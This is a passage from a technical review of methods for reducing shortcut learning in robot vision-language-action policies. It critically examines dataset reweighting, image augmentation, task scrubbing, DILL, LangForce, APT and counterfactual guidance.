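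Hejna and colleagues tested the Re-Mix weights on 11 RT-X datasets with 350,000 demonstrations. On real WidowX and Franka arms, policies trained with these weights outperformed those trained with sampling by dataset size by 38% on average, and those trained with the experts' weights by 32%. When the researchers used the weights to discard three quarters of the data, average success was 82.5% with Re-Mix, 52.5% with the experts' weights and 37.5% with sampling by size. But Re-Mix made no notable difference on the full Bridge dataset, which they divided into 32 scenes.

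Xing and colleagues interpret these results as support for their account of shortcuts. They say that Re-Mix reduced the weight of fragmented datasets, such as Cable Routing and Kuka, and increased the weight of more cohesive ones, such as Toto. The table includes these three datasets and a fourth that they don't mention in this context.

| Dataset | Share by size | Experts' weight | Re-Mix's weight |
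|---|---|---|---|
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Cable Routing | 0.43% | 1.56% | 0.20% |
| Toto | 3.42% | 4.13% | 16.3% |
| Berkeley UR5 | 1.01% | 1.22% | 2.37% |

Hejna and colleagues' reasons for the weights vary by dataset. Kuka's recordings came from a robot acting autonomously, so its actions may be of lower quality. Cable Routing is easy to fit because it has no gripper actions. Toto's actions have an unusual distribution that remains hard to fit even after rescaling. The researchers warn that giving such datasets more weight is not necessarily desirable.

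Berkeley UR5 is a more serious problem for Xing and colleagues' interpretation. They cite it as an example of harmful fragmentation because its background changed along with the task, yet Re-Mix more than doubled its weight. Re-Mix's weights also don't weaken the correlation between scene and task in the mixture model. This report calculates that if the 11 datasets had no tasks or scenes in common, the scene would provide 2.18 bits of information about the task with sampling by size and 2.32 bits with Re-Mix's weights. Re-Mix probably helped for reasons other than fragmentation, such as giving more weight to data with better actions.

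Xing and colleagues also point to RT-X's small, filtered selection of datasets as a way of reducing OXE's flaws. In the mixture model, using fewer datasets weakens the correlation only slightly. With four objects and four viewpoints in each disjoint sub-dataset, cutting the number of sub-datasets from 27 to 11 lowers the normalised mutual information from 0.70 to 0.63. The choice of datasets matters more than their number, since a selection in which several datasets share tasks could lower the mutual information further.

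Re-Mix takes a lot of compute because it trains two additional policies at close to full size. In *ProMix*, Sima, Xue and Guo (2026) instead found weights with two small models, which took 11 GPU-hours. They estimate that a full-scale search for a policy with seven billion parameters would take 192 GPU-hours. They tested the weights on 9,500 OXE episodes in seven groups. Average success was 76.2% with ProMix, 74.8% with Re-Mix and 68.4% with equal weights. They regard ProMix and Re-Mix as comparable because their confidence intervals overlap.

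Sima and colleagues list success rates for five of the seven groups, and all five improved over equal weights. But the averages across all seven imply that the other two, wiping tables and handling mugs, fell from about 80% to about 75%.

Weighting cannot add combinations of robot and task that are missing from the data. Each group in their data pairs one type of task with one robot. Only a WidowX opens drawers and only a Hello Robot Stretch opens doors, so no choice of weights can give the policy an example of a WidowX opening a door. They did not test whether the policy had learned to associate the robot with the task.

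### What weighting leaves unchanged

In this example, two disjoint sub-datasets each have four equally common tasks and four equally common scenes. If one makes up a share $w$ of the training samples, the mutual information between task and scene is $h(w)$, the entropy of the two shares. Each factor has an entropy of $2+h(w)$ bits, so the normalised mutual information is $h(w)/(2+h(w))$. The table gives this reference's calculations for three choices of weights.

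| Weights | Mutual information | Normalised | Uncertainty about the task once the scene is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1.00 bit | 0.33 | 2 bits |
| 90:10 | 0.47 bits | 0.19 | 2 bits |
| 99:1 | 0.08 bits | 0.04 | 2 bits |

The normalised value falls almost to zero only because the smaller sub-dataset has become rare. Every scene still identifies its own group of four tasks, and the policy has still never seen any of the rare scenes with a task from the other sub-dataset. Choosing weights to minimise normalised mutual information would therefore discard most of the pool without adding any crossed combinations.

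Reweighting helps when the pool contains some demonstrations that break the correlation. Suppose task A has 90 demonstrations from the left and 10 from the right, while task B has 10 from the left and 90 from the right. Sampling each of the 20 unusual demonstrations nine times as often as the others makes all four combinations equally common, which removes the correlation between task and side. Reweighting each laboratory's data as a whole usually can't do this, because the unusual demonstrations may be spread over several laboratories.

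The drawback is that 20 demonstrations now provide half of the training samples. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted dataset is worth about 72 equally weighted demonstrations instead of 200. The policy may also memorise those 20 because it sees them so often. Hejna and colleagues had to guard against this kind of overfitting because some robot datasets have as few as 100 demonstrations.

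It makes sense to give more weight to tasks that several sub-datasets share. In the earlier design with 20 demonstrations of each of two unshared tasks, adding 10 demonstrations of a shared task lowered the normalised value to 0.63. Sampling those 10 four times as often would lower it to 0.40, the same as recording 40 demonstrations of the shared task. However, very few tasks in OXE occur in more than one sub-dataset, at least when tasks are matched by their exact wording.

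Selecting the most visually unusual demonstrations is a poor substitute. Hejna and colleagues tried this on Bridge, grouping demonstrations by their CLIP image features and discarding those closest to the centre of each group. Policies trained on the remaining quarter performed poorly, perhaps because CLIP's features don't represent robot recordings well. Even with better features, a visually varied subset could show each task only in its own scenes.

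### Generating views from another camera

Image editing can add combinations that are missing from the dataset, which reweighting can't do. Xing and colleagues tested this in their two-camera experiment with π0, in which each camera had filmed only one task. They used ZeroNVS, a network that generates new views of a scene from a single image, to recreate every left-camera image from the right camera's viewpoint and vice versa. The recorded movements stay valid because the arm has to do the same thing wherever the camera is.

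After fine-tuning on the augmented data, π0's shortcut degree fell from 0.6 to 0.15 and its OOD success rate rose from 0.2 to 0.55. If each result covers 20 crossed trials, successes rose from 4 to 11, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time. The evidence for higher success is therefore suggestive but not strong.

A shortcut degree of 0.15 over 20 trials could mean three clear shortcuts or six ambiguous trials. Even if there were six ambiguous trials, at least three of the nine failures would have been attempts at the correct task. π0 had therefore mostly stopped attempting the wrong task, but it still couldn't always complete the correct one.

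Recording a third task from both cameras gave better results than this augmentation, with a shortcut degree of 0 and a success rate of 0.75. In principle, though, the augmentation contradicts the shortcut more directly, because it shows the original tasks from the opposite cameras. The difference in success could easily be chance, since 11 and 15 successes out of 20 are compatible with the same underlying rate. Imperfect images could also explain it, because ZeroNVS has to generate whatever the original camera could not see, and errors near the gripper or the target could make a grasp fail.

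### Swapping the objects

If each object appears in only one scene, a team can instead edit the objects in the recorded images. Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot that put a banana or a watermelon on a plate. The left camera filmed the banana task with a yellow tablecloth, and the right camera filmed the watermelon task without one. Each task had 20 demonstrations, with only its own object on the table.

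Their procedure for editing the images works as follows:

1. Use Grounded-SAM2, a tool that finds and outlines objects named in text, to cut every target object out of the first image of each episode. These cut-outs form a library.
2. In each image, outline the object that the instruction names, record its position, and erase it.
3. Fill the hole with an inpainting model, which generates a plausible background.
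4. Paste a different object from the library at the recorded position. It becomes the new target, so the instruction has to name it.
5. Paste the original object somewhere else in the scene as a distractor.

Without the last step, the table would hold only one object, and the policy could infer the task from it without using the instruction. The distractor goes to one of two fixed locations in the real-robot version and to a random valid location in SIMPLER.

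For the SIMPLER test, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful runs that pretrained policies had produced in the simulator, 116 in the RT-1 setting and 126 in the Bridge setting. They then gave the model instructions that conflicted with the original pairings of objects and scenes.

| Test | Shortcut degree without augmentation | With object swapping |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 1.0 | 0.68 |
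| Real robot | 0.8 | 0.25 |

These scores measure which task π0 attempted, not whether it succeeded. Xing and colleagues did not focus on success because precise outlining and inpainting were difficult across different robots and backgrounds, and they used a simplified procedure. Even with object swapping, behaviour in SIMPLER remained closer to the shortcut than to the instruction.

#### A gap in the real-robot test

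The real-robot test may also overstate how well π0 followed instructions. The table shows the combinations the procedure creates if the library contains only a banana and a watermelon.

| Scene | Image | Objects on the table | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left camera, tablecloth | Original | Banana | Banana |
| Left camera, tablecloth | Augmented | Both | Watermelon |
| Right camera, no tablecloth | Original | Watermelon | Watermelon |
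| Right camera, no tablecloth | Augmented | Both | Banana |

When both objects are on the table, the scene still determines the target, but the pairing is reversed. A policy could learn to pick up the watermelon whenever it sees two objects and a tablecloth, and it would make no mistakes in training even if it ignored the instruction.

In the test, both objects were on the table and the instruction always named the one that had not originally belonged to the scene, so the reversed rule gives the right answer in every crossed trial. Nothing shows that π0 learned this rule, but these trials can't exclude that possibility.

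A team using this method should therefore also create images in which the original object remains the target and the other object is the distractor. Scenes with both objects on the table would then appear with either instruction. The test should also pair these scenes with both instructions, so that a policy can succeed in every trial only by using the instruction. The problem is less severe in SIMPLER if the library there has more than two objects, because the scene then rules out one target without identifying the right one.

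### Replacing the robot

The arm in the image can also identify a sub-dataset. Ji and colleagues replaced the arm on a much larger scale than Xing and colleagues did in either of their experiments. For OXE-AugE, they took about 550,000 trajectories from 16 OXE datasets and created versions with up to nine robots, for a total of over 4.4 million trajectories. Octo also uses 14 of these datasets, which make up 58% of the sampling weight in its training mixture.

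The AugE-Toolkit software first finds the original robot in each image. A segmentation network outlines the robot but makes mistakes near the gripper. A simulator can draw the robot's exact outline from its recorded pose, but the drawing may be in the wrong place because many datasets don't record the camera's position. The software shifts the simulated outline to match the network's, removes pixels that are too far from it, and combines the two.

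A video inpainting network then fills in the background. The simulator moves a different robot so that its gripper follows the original path, and the software pastes this robot into the scene. The software also tries different positions for the new robot's base, because a small arm may not reach every point that a large arm reached. If no position works, it discards the trajectory. WidowX couldn't reach far enough for many trajectories in RT-1 and Language Table, so neither dataset has a WidowX version.

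The method is practical for a large pool. Generating a 50-frame clip takes about 25 seconds per robot, and 32 parallel processes can produce up to 75 clips a minute. At that rate, 3.9 million such clips would take about five weeks. Xing and colleagues had not attempted to augment all of OXE, citing artefacts and the amount of computation required as obstacles.

#### What the experiments measured

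Ji and colleagues took 200 demonstrations by a Franka arm for each of five simulated tasks and created versions with four other arms. They trained a separate Diffusion Policy for each combination of task and training data. Policies trained only on images of the new arm succeeded in 26–65% of trials with that arm, depending on the arm. Adding the original Franka data raised the success rate by 9–19%, and adding data for the other augmented arms raised it little further.

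More arms made a clearer difference when the test arm was absent from the training data. Training on three other augmented arms worked substantially better than training on one. Training on more arms also improved results on the Franka itself when the lighting changed or black rectangles covered parts of the image. Ji and colleagues suggest that the policies learned to focus more on the gripper's position relative to the object and less on the arm's appearance.

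OpenVLA and π0 were then fine-tuned on recordings from Bridge, which show a WidowX, and tested on a real Franka arm with two grippers. Each gripper was tested on four tasks, with 10 trials per task. Augmenting the data with the full set of robots improved the average result by 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for π0. With a modified gripper that did not appear in the augmented data, the two models reached 75% and 82%.

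Ji and colleagues describe the gains of 24–45% as improvements on unseen combinations of robot and gripper. One of the two test combinations, the Franka with its standard gripper, appears in the augmented data, although Bridge contains no real Franka. The percentages are based on average scores that include partial credit. A robot earned 0.3 for heading towards the object and trying to grasp it, 0.5 for grasping it, 0.8 for carrying it the right way and 1 for placing it.

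None of these experiments directly tests for a shortcut. In the simulated study, each policy was trained on only one task, so it couldn't switch to another. In the real tests, the instructions didn't conflict with a task that training had paired with the Franka. The gains could come entirely from better control of an unfamiliar-looking arm. A direct test would swap the robots between tasks that appear only with a WidowX in Bridge and tasks that appear only with RT-1's own robot, then record which task each policy attempts.

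Even if the augmentation made every robot equally common in all 16 datasets, the tables, walls and camera angles could still reveal which dataset a sample came from. Ji and colleagues suggest combining robot replacement with changes to the viewpoint, background and objects.

### How much synthetic data to mix in

In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the share of synthetic data as something to optimise. They argue that it must be large enough to remove the shortcut, but not so large that it outweighs the accurate information in the real recordings.

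The MVAug generator changes the background and lighting of a complete demonstration. An image editor alters the first frame from the main camera, following a text prompt such as "dusk". A video model then applies the new look to the whole recording from every camera. The model also receives the outlines of objects in the original video, which keeps the movements the same. It regularly compares the camera views to keep them consistent.

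Finding the best share by trial and error would be slow, because each fine-tuning run of π0 took about 50 hours on eight H100 processors. Tong and colleagues instead calculate a signal-to-noise ratio from the images before training. For a synthetic share $\lambda$, they extract a feature vector $f$ from each image with a pretrained network and find $w_1$, the direction in which the vectors vary most. Then

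$$\text{SNR}(\lambda) = \frac{\big|\mathbb{E}[f^\top w_1]\big|}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[f^\top w_1]}}.$$

If the average along this direction is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, the ratio is 3. As the share of synthetic data grows, the ratio can rise to a peak and then fall to a low point, called the decoherence point. The chosen share is the one with the highest ratio before that point.

They check the choice with a robustness score that rises as errors in unfamiliar conditions shrink and falls as errors in familiar ones grow. If adding synthetic data cuts errors in unfamiliar conditions by 40% but raises errors in familiar ones by 25%, the score is $40 \times 1/1.25 = 32$. The errors are differences between predicted and recorded movements, so the score can be computed without running the robot, but it can't show which task the robot would have attempted.

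Tong and colleagues report that the method improved OOD success by over 54% on a real two-armed robot that picked up a toy and folded clothes. They compared it with policies trained only on real data, which doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right share of synthetic data from the benefit of having any at all.

The signal-to-noise ratio also doesn't account for the tasks. It depends only on the images, so swapping instructions between demonstrations wouldn't change it. A dataset in which every background appears with every task could have the same ratio as one in which each task has its own backgrounds. The ratio may help detect unstable training, but anyone concerned about shortcuts also has to check which backgrounds appear with which tasks.

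The best share also depends on the pairings. Suppose a dataset has two equally common tasks, each recorded against its own background, and the generator makes perfect images. The table, calculated for this reference, compares two ways of choosing the background for the synthetic copies.

| Synthetic share | Normalised mutual information, backgrounds exchanged | Normalised mutual information, background picked at random from the two |
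|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

If every synthetic copy gets the other task's background, half the data should be synthetic. A larger synthetic share creates the opposite correlation, and with synthetic data alone, the background identifies the task as reliably as it did in the real data. If each copy's background is instead picked at random from the two, a larger synthetic share always weakens the correlation, but about half of the copies repeat a combination that the real data already contain.

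### Problems that editing can introduce

The calculation above assumes that generated images are indistinguishable from real ones. But generated images usually contain artefacts, such as blurred edges or inconsistent shadows, which a policy may use as a new cue. In the two-camera experiment, every real image from the left shows the tissue bag task and every generated one shows the snack bag task. On the right, the pairing is reversed.

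A policy can no longer identify the task from the viewpoint alone or the artefacts alone, but it can do so every time by combining the two cues. When the robot runs, all its images are real, so a policy that follows this rule makes the same wrong choices as it would with the original shortcut. This rule could explain why π0's shortcut degree stopped at 0.15, although Xing and colleagues did not test for it.

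OXE-AugE has a similar weakness. Among its 16 datasets, only Bridge shows a real WidowX, and any WidowX in another dataset is a computer rendering. If a policy can distinguish real robots from rendered ones, it can still use the robot's appearance to identify the source dataset.

One remedy is to edit all the images in the same way. A team could use ZeroNVS to generate both the left and right views of each scene, so that artefacts appear with every combination. It could also cut out the original object and paste it back, or draw a simulated WidowX over the real one. To check the result, it could hide the target objects and train a classifier to predict the task from the rest of the image. If the classifier does better than chance on new episodes, some cue remains.

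Edited images can also stop matching the recorded actions. When Ji and colleagues generated the new arms with a diffusion model instead of a simulator, policy performance dropped by 27–30%. They attribute the drop to errors by the diffusion model, which sometimes drew the gripper in the wrong position or with an inconsistent shape. The simulator avoids most of these errors. In most datasets, it replayed more than 95% of trajectories to within 0.25 centimetres.

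Pasting a flat image of the robot into the scene creates a different mismatch, because the software doesn't account for objects that should hide part of the arm. Swapping objects in the image leaves the recorded action unchanged, even though a gripper that closed on a banana would have to open wider for a watermelon. It is safer to swap objects of similar size and shape that the robot can grasp in the same way. Methods that use 3D point clouds can also move an object and recompute the arm's path to match.

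Editing backgrounds doesn't help, even if the edited images are perfect, unless different tasks appear in the same scenes. Suppose a team gives each of two tasks 50 new backgrounds, with kitchens for one task and offices for the other. The dataset looks far more varied, and the normalised mutual information between task and background falls from 1 to 0.26, but every background still identifies its task. If both tasks used the same 50 backgrounds equally often, the value would fall to zero with half as many backgrounds.

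## Changing the training when the data stay as they are

A team that can neither record new demonstrations nor convincingly edit the old ones has to leave the correlation in its data. It can still change the training loss, the order in which parts of the model learn, the inputs, or the way the finished policy computes its movements. If the scene always identifies the task in training, a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its loss, so each of these methods has to add something that makes the policy use the instruction.

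### Task scrubbing

To make the task harder to infer from the image, Gerigk and colleagues attach a small classifier to the VLA's vision network during training. Each training step works as follows:

1. The vision network converts the camera images into visual tokens, each a list of numbers describing part of an image.
2. The classifier averages the tokens and predicts which task the demonstration shows.
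3. Training adjusts the classifier to improve this prediction.
4. Training adjusts the vision network to make the same prediction worse. It also adjusts the policy to predict the demonstrated movement, as usual.

The fourth step uses gradient reversal, a technique that researchers had developed to make data from different sources hard to tell apart. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + w\,L_{\text{task}},$$

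where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy loss and $w$ sets the strength of the scrubbing. The gradient of $L_{\text{task}}$ changes sign on its way back to the vision network, whose weights $\theta$ therefore move in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{action}} + w\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}}.$$

The method needs a task label for every demonstration and a trainable vision network. SmolVLA normally keeps its vision network frozen, so Gerigk and colleagues added a small trainable adapter that has no effect at the start of training. The robot doesn't need the classifier once training ends.

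The table shows averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing, for the two-task tests in which the cue was viewpoint (LIBERO) or background (RoboTwin).

| Model | LIBERO, OOD success | LIBERO, shortcut rate | LIBERO, in-distribution success | RoboTwin, OOD success | RoboTwin, shortcut rate | RoboTwin, in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73% | 0 → 0% | 62 → 74% | 5 → 86% | 0 → 0% | 98 → 95% |
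| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64% | 45 → 0% | 37 → 66% | 0 → 83% | 100 → 0% | 90 → 89% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64% | 17 → 0% | 34 → 66% | 0 → 45% | 100 → 0% | 95 → 50% |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26% | 100 → 0% | 50 → 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| π0 | 0 → 48% | 99 → 0% | 70 → 69% | 0 → 62% | 100 → 0% | 94 → 85% |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28% | 100 → 28% | 66 → 45% | 0 → 39% | 100 → 39% | 97 → 57% |

Only π0.5 still took the shortcut. On LIBERO, two of its three runs stopped taking it, but the third took it in about 90% of crossed trials. On RoboTwin, the standard deviation between runs was only 9 percentage points, so all three must have taken the shortcut in more than a quarter of trials. π0.5 also became much worse at the original pairings.

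On the real robot, with both the cup's colour and the blue towel as cues, SmolVLA's successes rose after scrubbing from 19 to 37 out of 40 crossed trials, and SmolVLA-V1's rose from 0 to 40. Neither model then took the shortcut. With colour as the only cue, SmolVLA's successes rose from 31 to 38 and SmolVLA-V1's from 23 to 35. Each figure comes from a single training run.

#### Choosing the strength

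Gerigk and colleagues chose $w$ separately for each model and simulator. They used one training run to find a value that reduced the shortcut rate and raised OOD success, if possible without lowering in-distribution success. The reported OOD figures are somewhat optimistic because the same kind of test guided the choice. They chose values ranging from 0.175 to 12 and have no reliable way to set $w$ from in-distribution results alone.

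The real-robot experiments reused the LIBERO values and still showed large improvements, which is stronger evidence. But SmolVLA-V1 needed a weight of 1 on LIBERO and 0.175 in RoboTwin, so a value that works in one setting may not suit another. Without an existing value to reuse, a team would have to run crossed trials to tune $w$. If it can do that, it can probably also record a few demonstrations in the crossed scenes, which would weaken the correlation in the training data.

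#### Why it works, and what could go wrong

Scrubbing doesn't remove task information from the image features. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but new classifiers trained on the finished policy could still identify the task. With two equally common tasks, an accuracy below 50% means the features still distinguish them, since reversing every answer would put it above 50%. The vision network seems to have changed its encoding faster than the classifier could adapt. The instruction stayed the same throughout, so it was the more dependable signal for choosing a movement.

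If this explanation is right, later fine-tuning without scrubbing could bring the shortcut back, because the cue would be stable again. Gerigk and colleagues did not test this.

The classifier also doesn't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. In the LIBERO test, the bowl's position identifies the task as well as the viewpoint does, and the robot needs to know where the bowl is. Scrubbing could make such information harder to use. This can't fully explain the loss of in-distribution success, because π0.5 and SmolVLA-VLM lost even more in RoboTwin, where the cube and both mats are present in either task.

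The attention penalty is simpler than scrubbing and worked almost as well for the two SmolVLA versions Gerigk and colleagues tested, with OOD success of 67% and 56%. It failed to stop π0 and π0.5 from taking the shortcut, and their OOD success was 3% and 0%. The penalty limits how much visual information the action tokens take in directly, but doesn't control which information gets through.

### Predicting the future without the scene

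Scrubbing acts on any feature that identifies the task, whereas Kim and colleagues specify in advance which features the policy should ignore. Their method, Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL), trains a policy to predict the next moments of a task using a representation that contains little information about camera angle, lighting or background.

DILL first trains two video networks, a task network and a scene network. The task network receives pairs made from one short clip with two different alterations, such as a new viewpoint and a new background. It learns to give both versions similar feature vectors. The scene network receives pairs of different clips with the same alteration, and learns to give those similar vectors. Both use a contrastive loss. For a batch of $B$ pairs with vectors $z_i$ and $z_i^+$, it is

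$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i,\,z_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}e^{\text{sim}(z_i,\,z_k^+)/\tau}},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is low when each vector is much closer to its own partner than to the others in the batch. A further penalty discourages correlation between the task vectors and the scene vectors.

The policy then learns to produce two vectors from the current image and instruction. One is a forecast of the task network's vector for the coming frames. The other summarises the present and should be uncorrelated with the scene network's vector. The part of the model that produces movements receives only these two vectors.

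Kim and colleagues compared DILL with partial versions of it on their crossed LIBERO test, which has five tasks on each side, to see which component matters.

| Training | In-distribution success | OOD success | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ordinary, with DILL's augmented data | 82% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Augmented data and a forecast of ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 0.65 |
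| DILL without the separate summary of the present | 60% | 44% | 0.06 |
| DILL without training the forecast | 50% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 0.05 |

Neither the augmented data alone nor forecasting ordinary features reduced the shortcut much. The shortcut nearly disappeared in every version that used the separated task and scene vectors, including the one that didn't train the forecast. The forecast mainly helped the policy perform the tasks under the original conditions, but full DILL's success rate there was still 16 points below that of ordinary training on the same augmented data.

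A real-robot test gave a similar result. The training data showed red targets only from the left and blue targets only from the right, and the test reversed these pairings. Success rose from 29.7% to 80.2%, and the shortcut degree fell from 0.47 to 0. A version that used the task vector for the present instead of the future did just as well, with 83.3% success and no shortcuts.

On the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, DILL averaged 69.1% success, compared with 38.2% for ordinary training on the same augmented data and 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. All three used only the main camera. On the unchanged tasks, DILL succeeded less often than OpenVLA-OFT (81.6% against 95.3%). The visual changes affect viewpoint, background, lighting and image noise, all of which DILL's augmentation also altered. But on the real robot, DILL also helped with shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which the augmentation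 did not include. Success there was 82%, compared with 64% for ordinary training.

On the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, DILL succeeded in only 2.9% of trials, compared with 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. The policy may have learned to treat each training instruction as a fixed code. The crossed test can't reveal this, because it uses the training wording. Someone who chose a remedy by shortcut degree alone could end up with a robot that follows only the exact instructions in its training data.

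The two video networks took 273 GPU-hours to train, and other projects can reuse them. Fine-tuning a policy with DILL takes 42% more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, but the policy takes only 0.3 milliseconds longer to produce each set of 30 movements.

### Rewarding movements that reveal the instruction

*LangForce* adds a term to the loss that should reward the policy for choosing movements specific to the instruction. The intended reward is

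$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}{p(a\mid o)} = \log p(\ell\mid a,o) - \log p(\ell\mid o).$$

Suppose two instructions are equally likely given the image, and the movement shows which one the person was following. The reward is then $\log_2 1 - \log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. If each scene in the data has only one task, the reward is 0 for every demonstrated movement, so even in theory the objective provides no training signal.

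To compare a policy with and without the instruction, *LangForce* adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, which pass information from the backbone to the action expert. Each token in the backbone can use only the tokens before it. Queries placed between the image and the instruction therefore use the image alone, while queries placed after both can use both. Training runs the model in both arrangements, with the loss

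$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{vision}} - \beta\,L_{\text{ratio}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ and $L_{\text{vision}}$ are the errors in the predicted movement with and without the instruction, and $L_{\text{ratio}}$ is used in place of the reward above. After training, the robot uses only the arrangement with the instruction, so the other one adds no computation.

The reward that *LangForce* computes differs from the one in its theory. It measures how well the model predicts the instruction from the image and the queries in the vision-only arrangement. Those queries depend only on the image, so they add no information about the demonstrated movement. Training also treats $\log p(\ell \mid o)$ as a constant, so the term teaches the model to predict the instruction from the image. *LangForce* warns that a loss of this kind can strengthen the shortcut.

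Even so, the full method did best in SIMPLER after training on Bridge and the RT-1 data. The table shows the average success rate on four Bridge tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.2% |
| Baseline, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Baseline with action queries | 57.5% |
| Both arrangements, without the reward | 61.3% |
| Reward, without training on vision-only movements | 63.3% |
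| Full method | 66.5% |

The baseline's success rates on the four tasks are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests 24 trials per task. If so, the 95% confidence interval for its overall success rate runs from about 45% to 65%, and the 11.3-point improvement is uncertain. *LangForce* reports 480 trials for its own tests, so the 9-point gain over the version with action queries is more reliable, but the stated theory doesn't explain that gain well.

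*LangForce* also argues that its model preserves a healthy uncertainty about the task. When predicting LIBERO-Goal instructions from images, the model had an average loss of 9.47 nats per token, compared with 8.51 for the baseline. But a model that gave equal probability to each of the ten possible instructions would have a loss of only 2.3 nats for the entire instruction. Both models therefore predicted the instructions very badly, and the higher loss isn't evidence of healthy uncertainty.

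On RoboCasa, the method raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%. In a real-robot test with four vegetables, all recorded in one scene, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120. When the block was red, a colour missing from the task's demonstrations, successes rose from 2 to 9 out of 30. These results are encouraging for instruction following, but none of the tests covered each task in each scene or measured how often the robot attempted the wrong task.

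### Learning to move before learning the instruction

Xu and colleagues propose a two-stage pretraining method called APT. They first train the action expert without instructions, keeping the backbone frozen. They then double the number of attention layers in the expert, add the instruction and train the whole model.

They argue that the first stage avoids shortcuts because every image has its own action. But an expert trained without instructions on a fragmented pool can only learn which actions usually go with each scene. By their own derivation, the instruction still can't reduce the loss by more than $\varepsilon$ in the second stage. Pretraining can't make the data penalise a policy that ignores language, but it could change which of several solutions with nearly equal loss the model finds, or protect the backbone from disruptive updates from an untrained expert.

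Xu and colleagues tested APT, LangForce and π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the LIBERO tasks in two ways. One swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction. The other changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. The averages over the four suites were calculated for this report from the published results.

| Method | Objects swapped | Different object named | Overall |
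|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| *LangForce* | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT, backbone protected from the expert's updates | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| APT, backbone trained too | 27% | 28% | 27% |

LangForce was much better than π0.5 at following a new instruction, but worse at finding an object that had moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relied too much on language and too little on the image. If so, its behavior would resemble the instruction shortcut, in which an arm goes to a named object's old location, but success rates can't confirm this. APT improved on both tests but still failed nearly three quarters of the time.

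### Strengthening the instruction when the robot runs

Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy unchanged and correct its movements as it runs. Their counterfactual action guidance predicts one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

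With $\omega = 1$, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the policy predicts a movement of 10 cm to the left from the scene alone and 4 cm to the left when it also receives the instruction, although the named object is on the right. With $\omega = 1.5$, the arm moves 1 cm to the left, and with $\omega = 3$, it moves 8 cm to the right. If the instruction doesn't change the prediction, no value of $\omega$ can help. Too large a value makes the movements inaccurate.

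The prediction without the instruction can come from the same policy with the instruction removed or from a second model trained without instructions. The table shows average success on the new instructions in LIBERO-CF and how often the robot completed the scene's old task instead.

| Model | New task, no guidance | New task, same policy | New task, second model | Old task, no guidance | Old task, same policy | Old task, second model |
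|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 78.6% | 76.3% | 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 45.0% | 27.6% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |

Guidance was much better at stopping the policy from doing the old task than at helping it complete the new one. With the second model, the rate at which π0 did the old task fell by 19 percentage points, but its success rate on the new one rose by less than 1 point. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

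Image generators that use similar guidance are usually trained with the text removed from random examples, so that they also learn to work without it. Training π0.5 this way cut its success rate on new tasks in the CF-Spatial suite from 24.4% to 3.7%. Removing the instruction during training probably taught the policy to act without it.

Fang and colleagues also compared guidance with collecting more data. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene and up to two demonstrations of each alternative task. The totals below cover four alternative tasks on a real robot.

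| Demonstrations of each alternative task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Guidance helped at every level, but two demonstrations without it did about as well as one with it. A team that can still use the robot may find it easier to record one more demonstration of each task. Guidance also increases the time to compute each set of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the second model nearly doubles the memory needed.

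Contrastive decoding amplifies the difference between a model's outputs for a real input and an altered one. The altered input could be an image with the target object hidden, which would emphasise the part of the movement that depends on that object. Gerigk and colleagues mention a related method, DeLock, which uses a contrasting prompt to recover knowledge the model had before fine-tuning.

### Restricting or directing what the model sees

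In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) train the policy to attend less to a background that reveals the task, which is less drastic than hiding it. They first train a small network to predict a mask from the image and instruction, with values near 1 on the robot and the objects it needs and near 0 elsewhere. To make the training masks, annotators selected the relevant objects in frames of robot recordings, and software extended each selection through the video.

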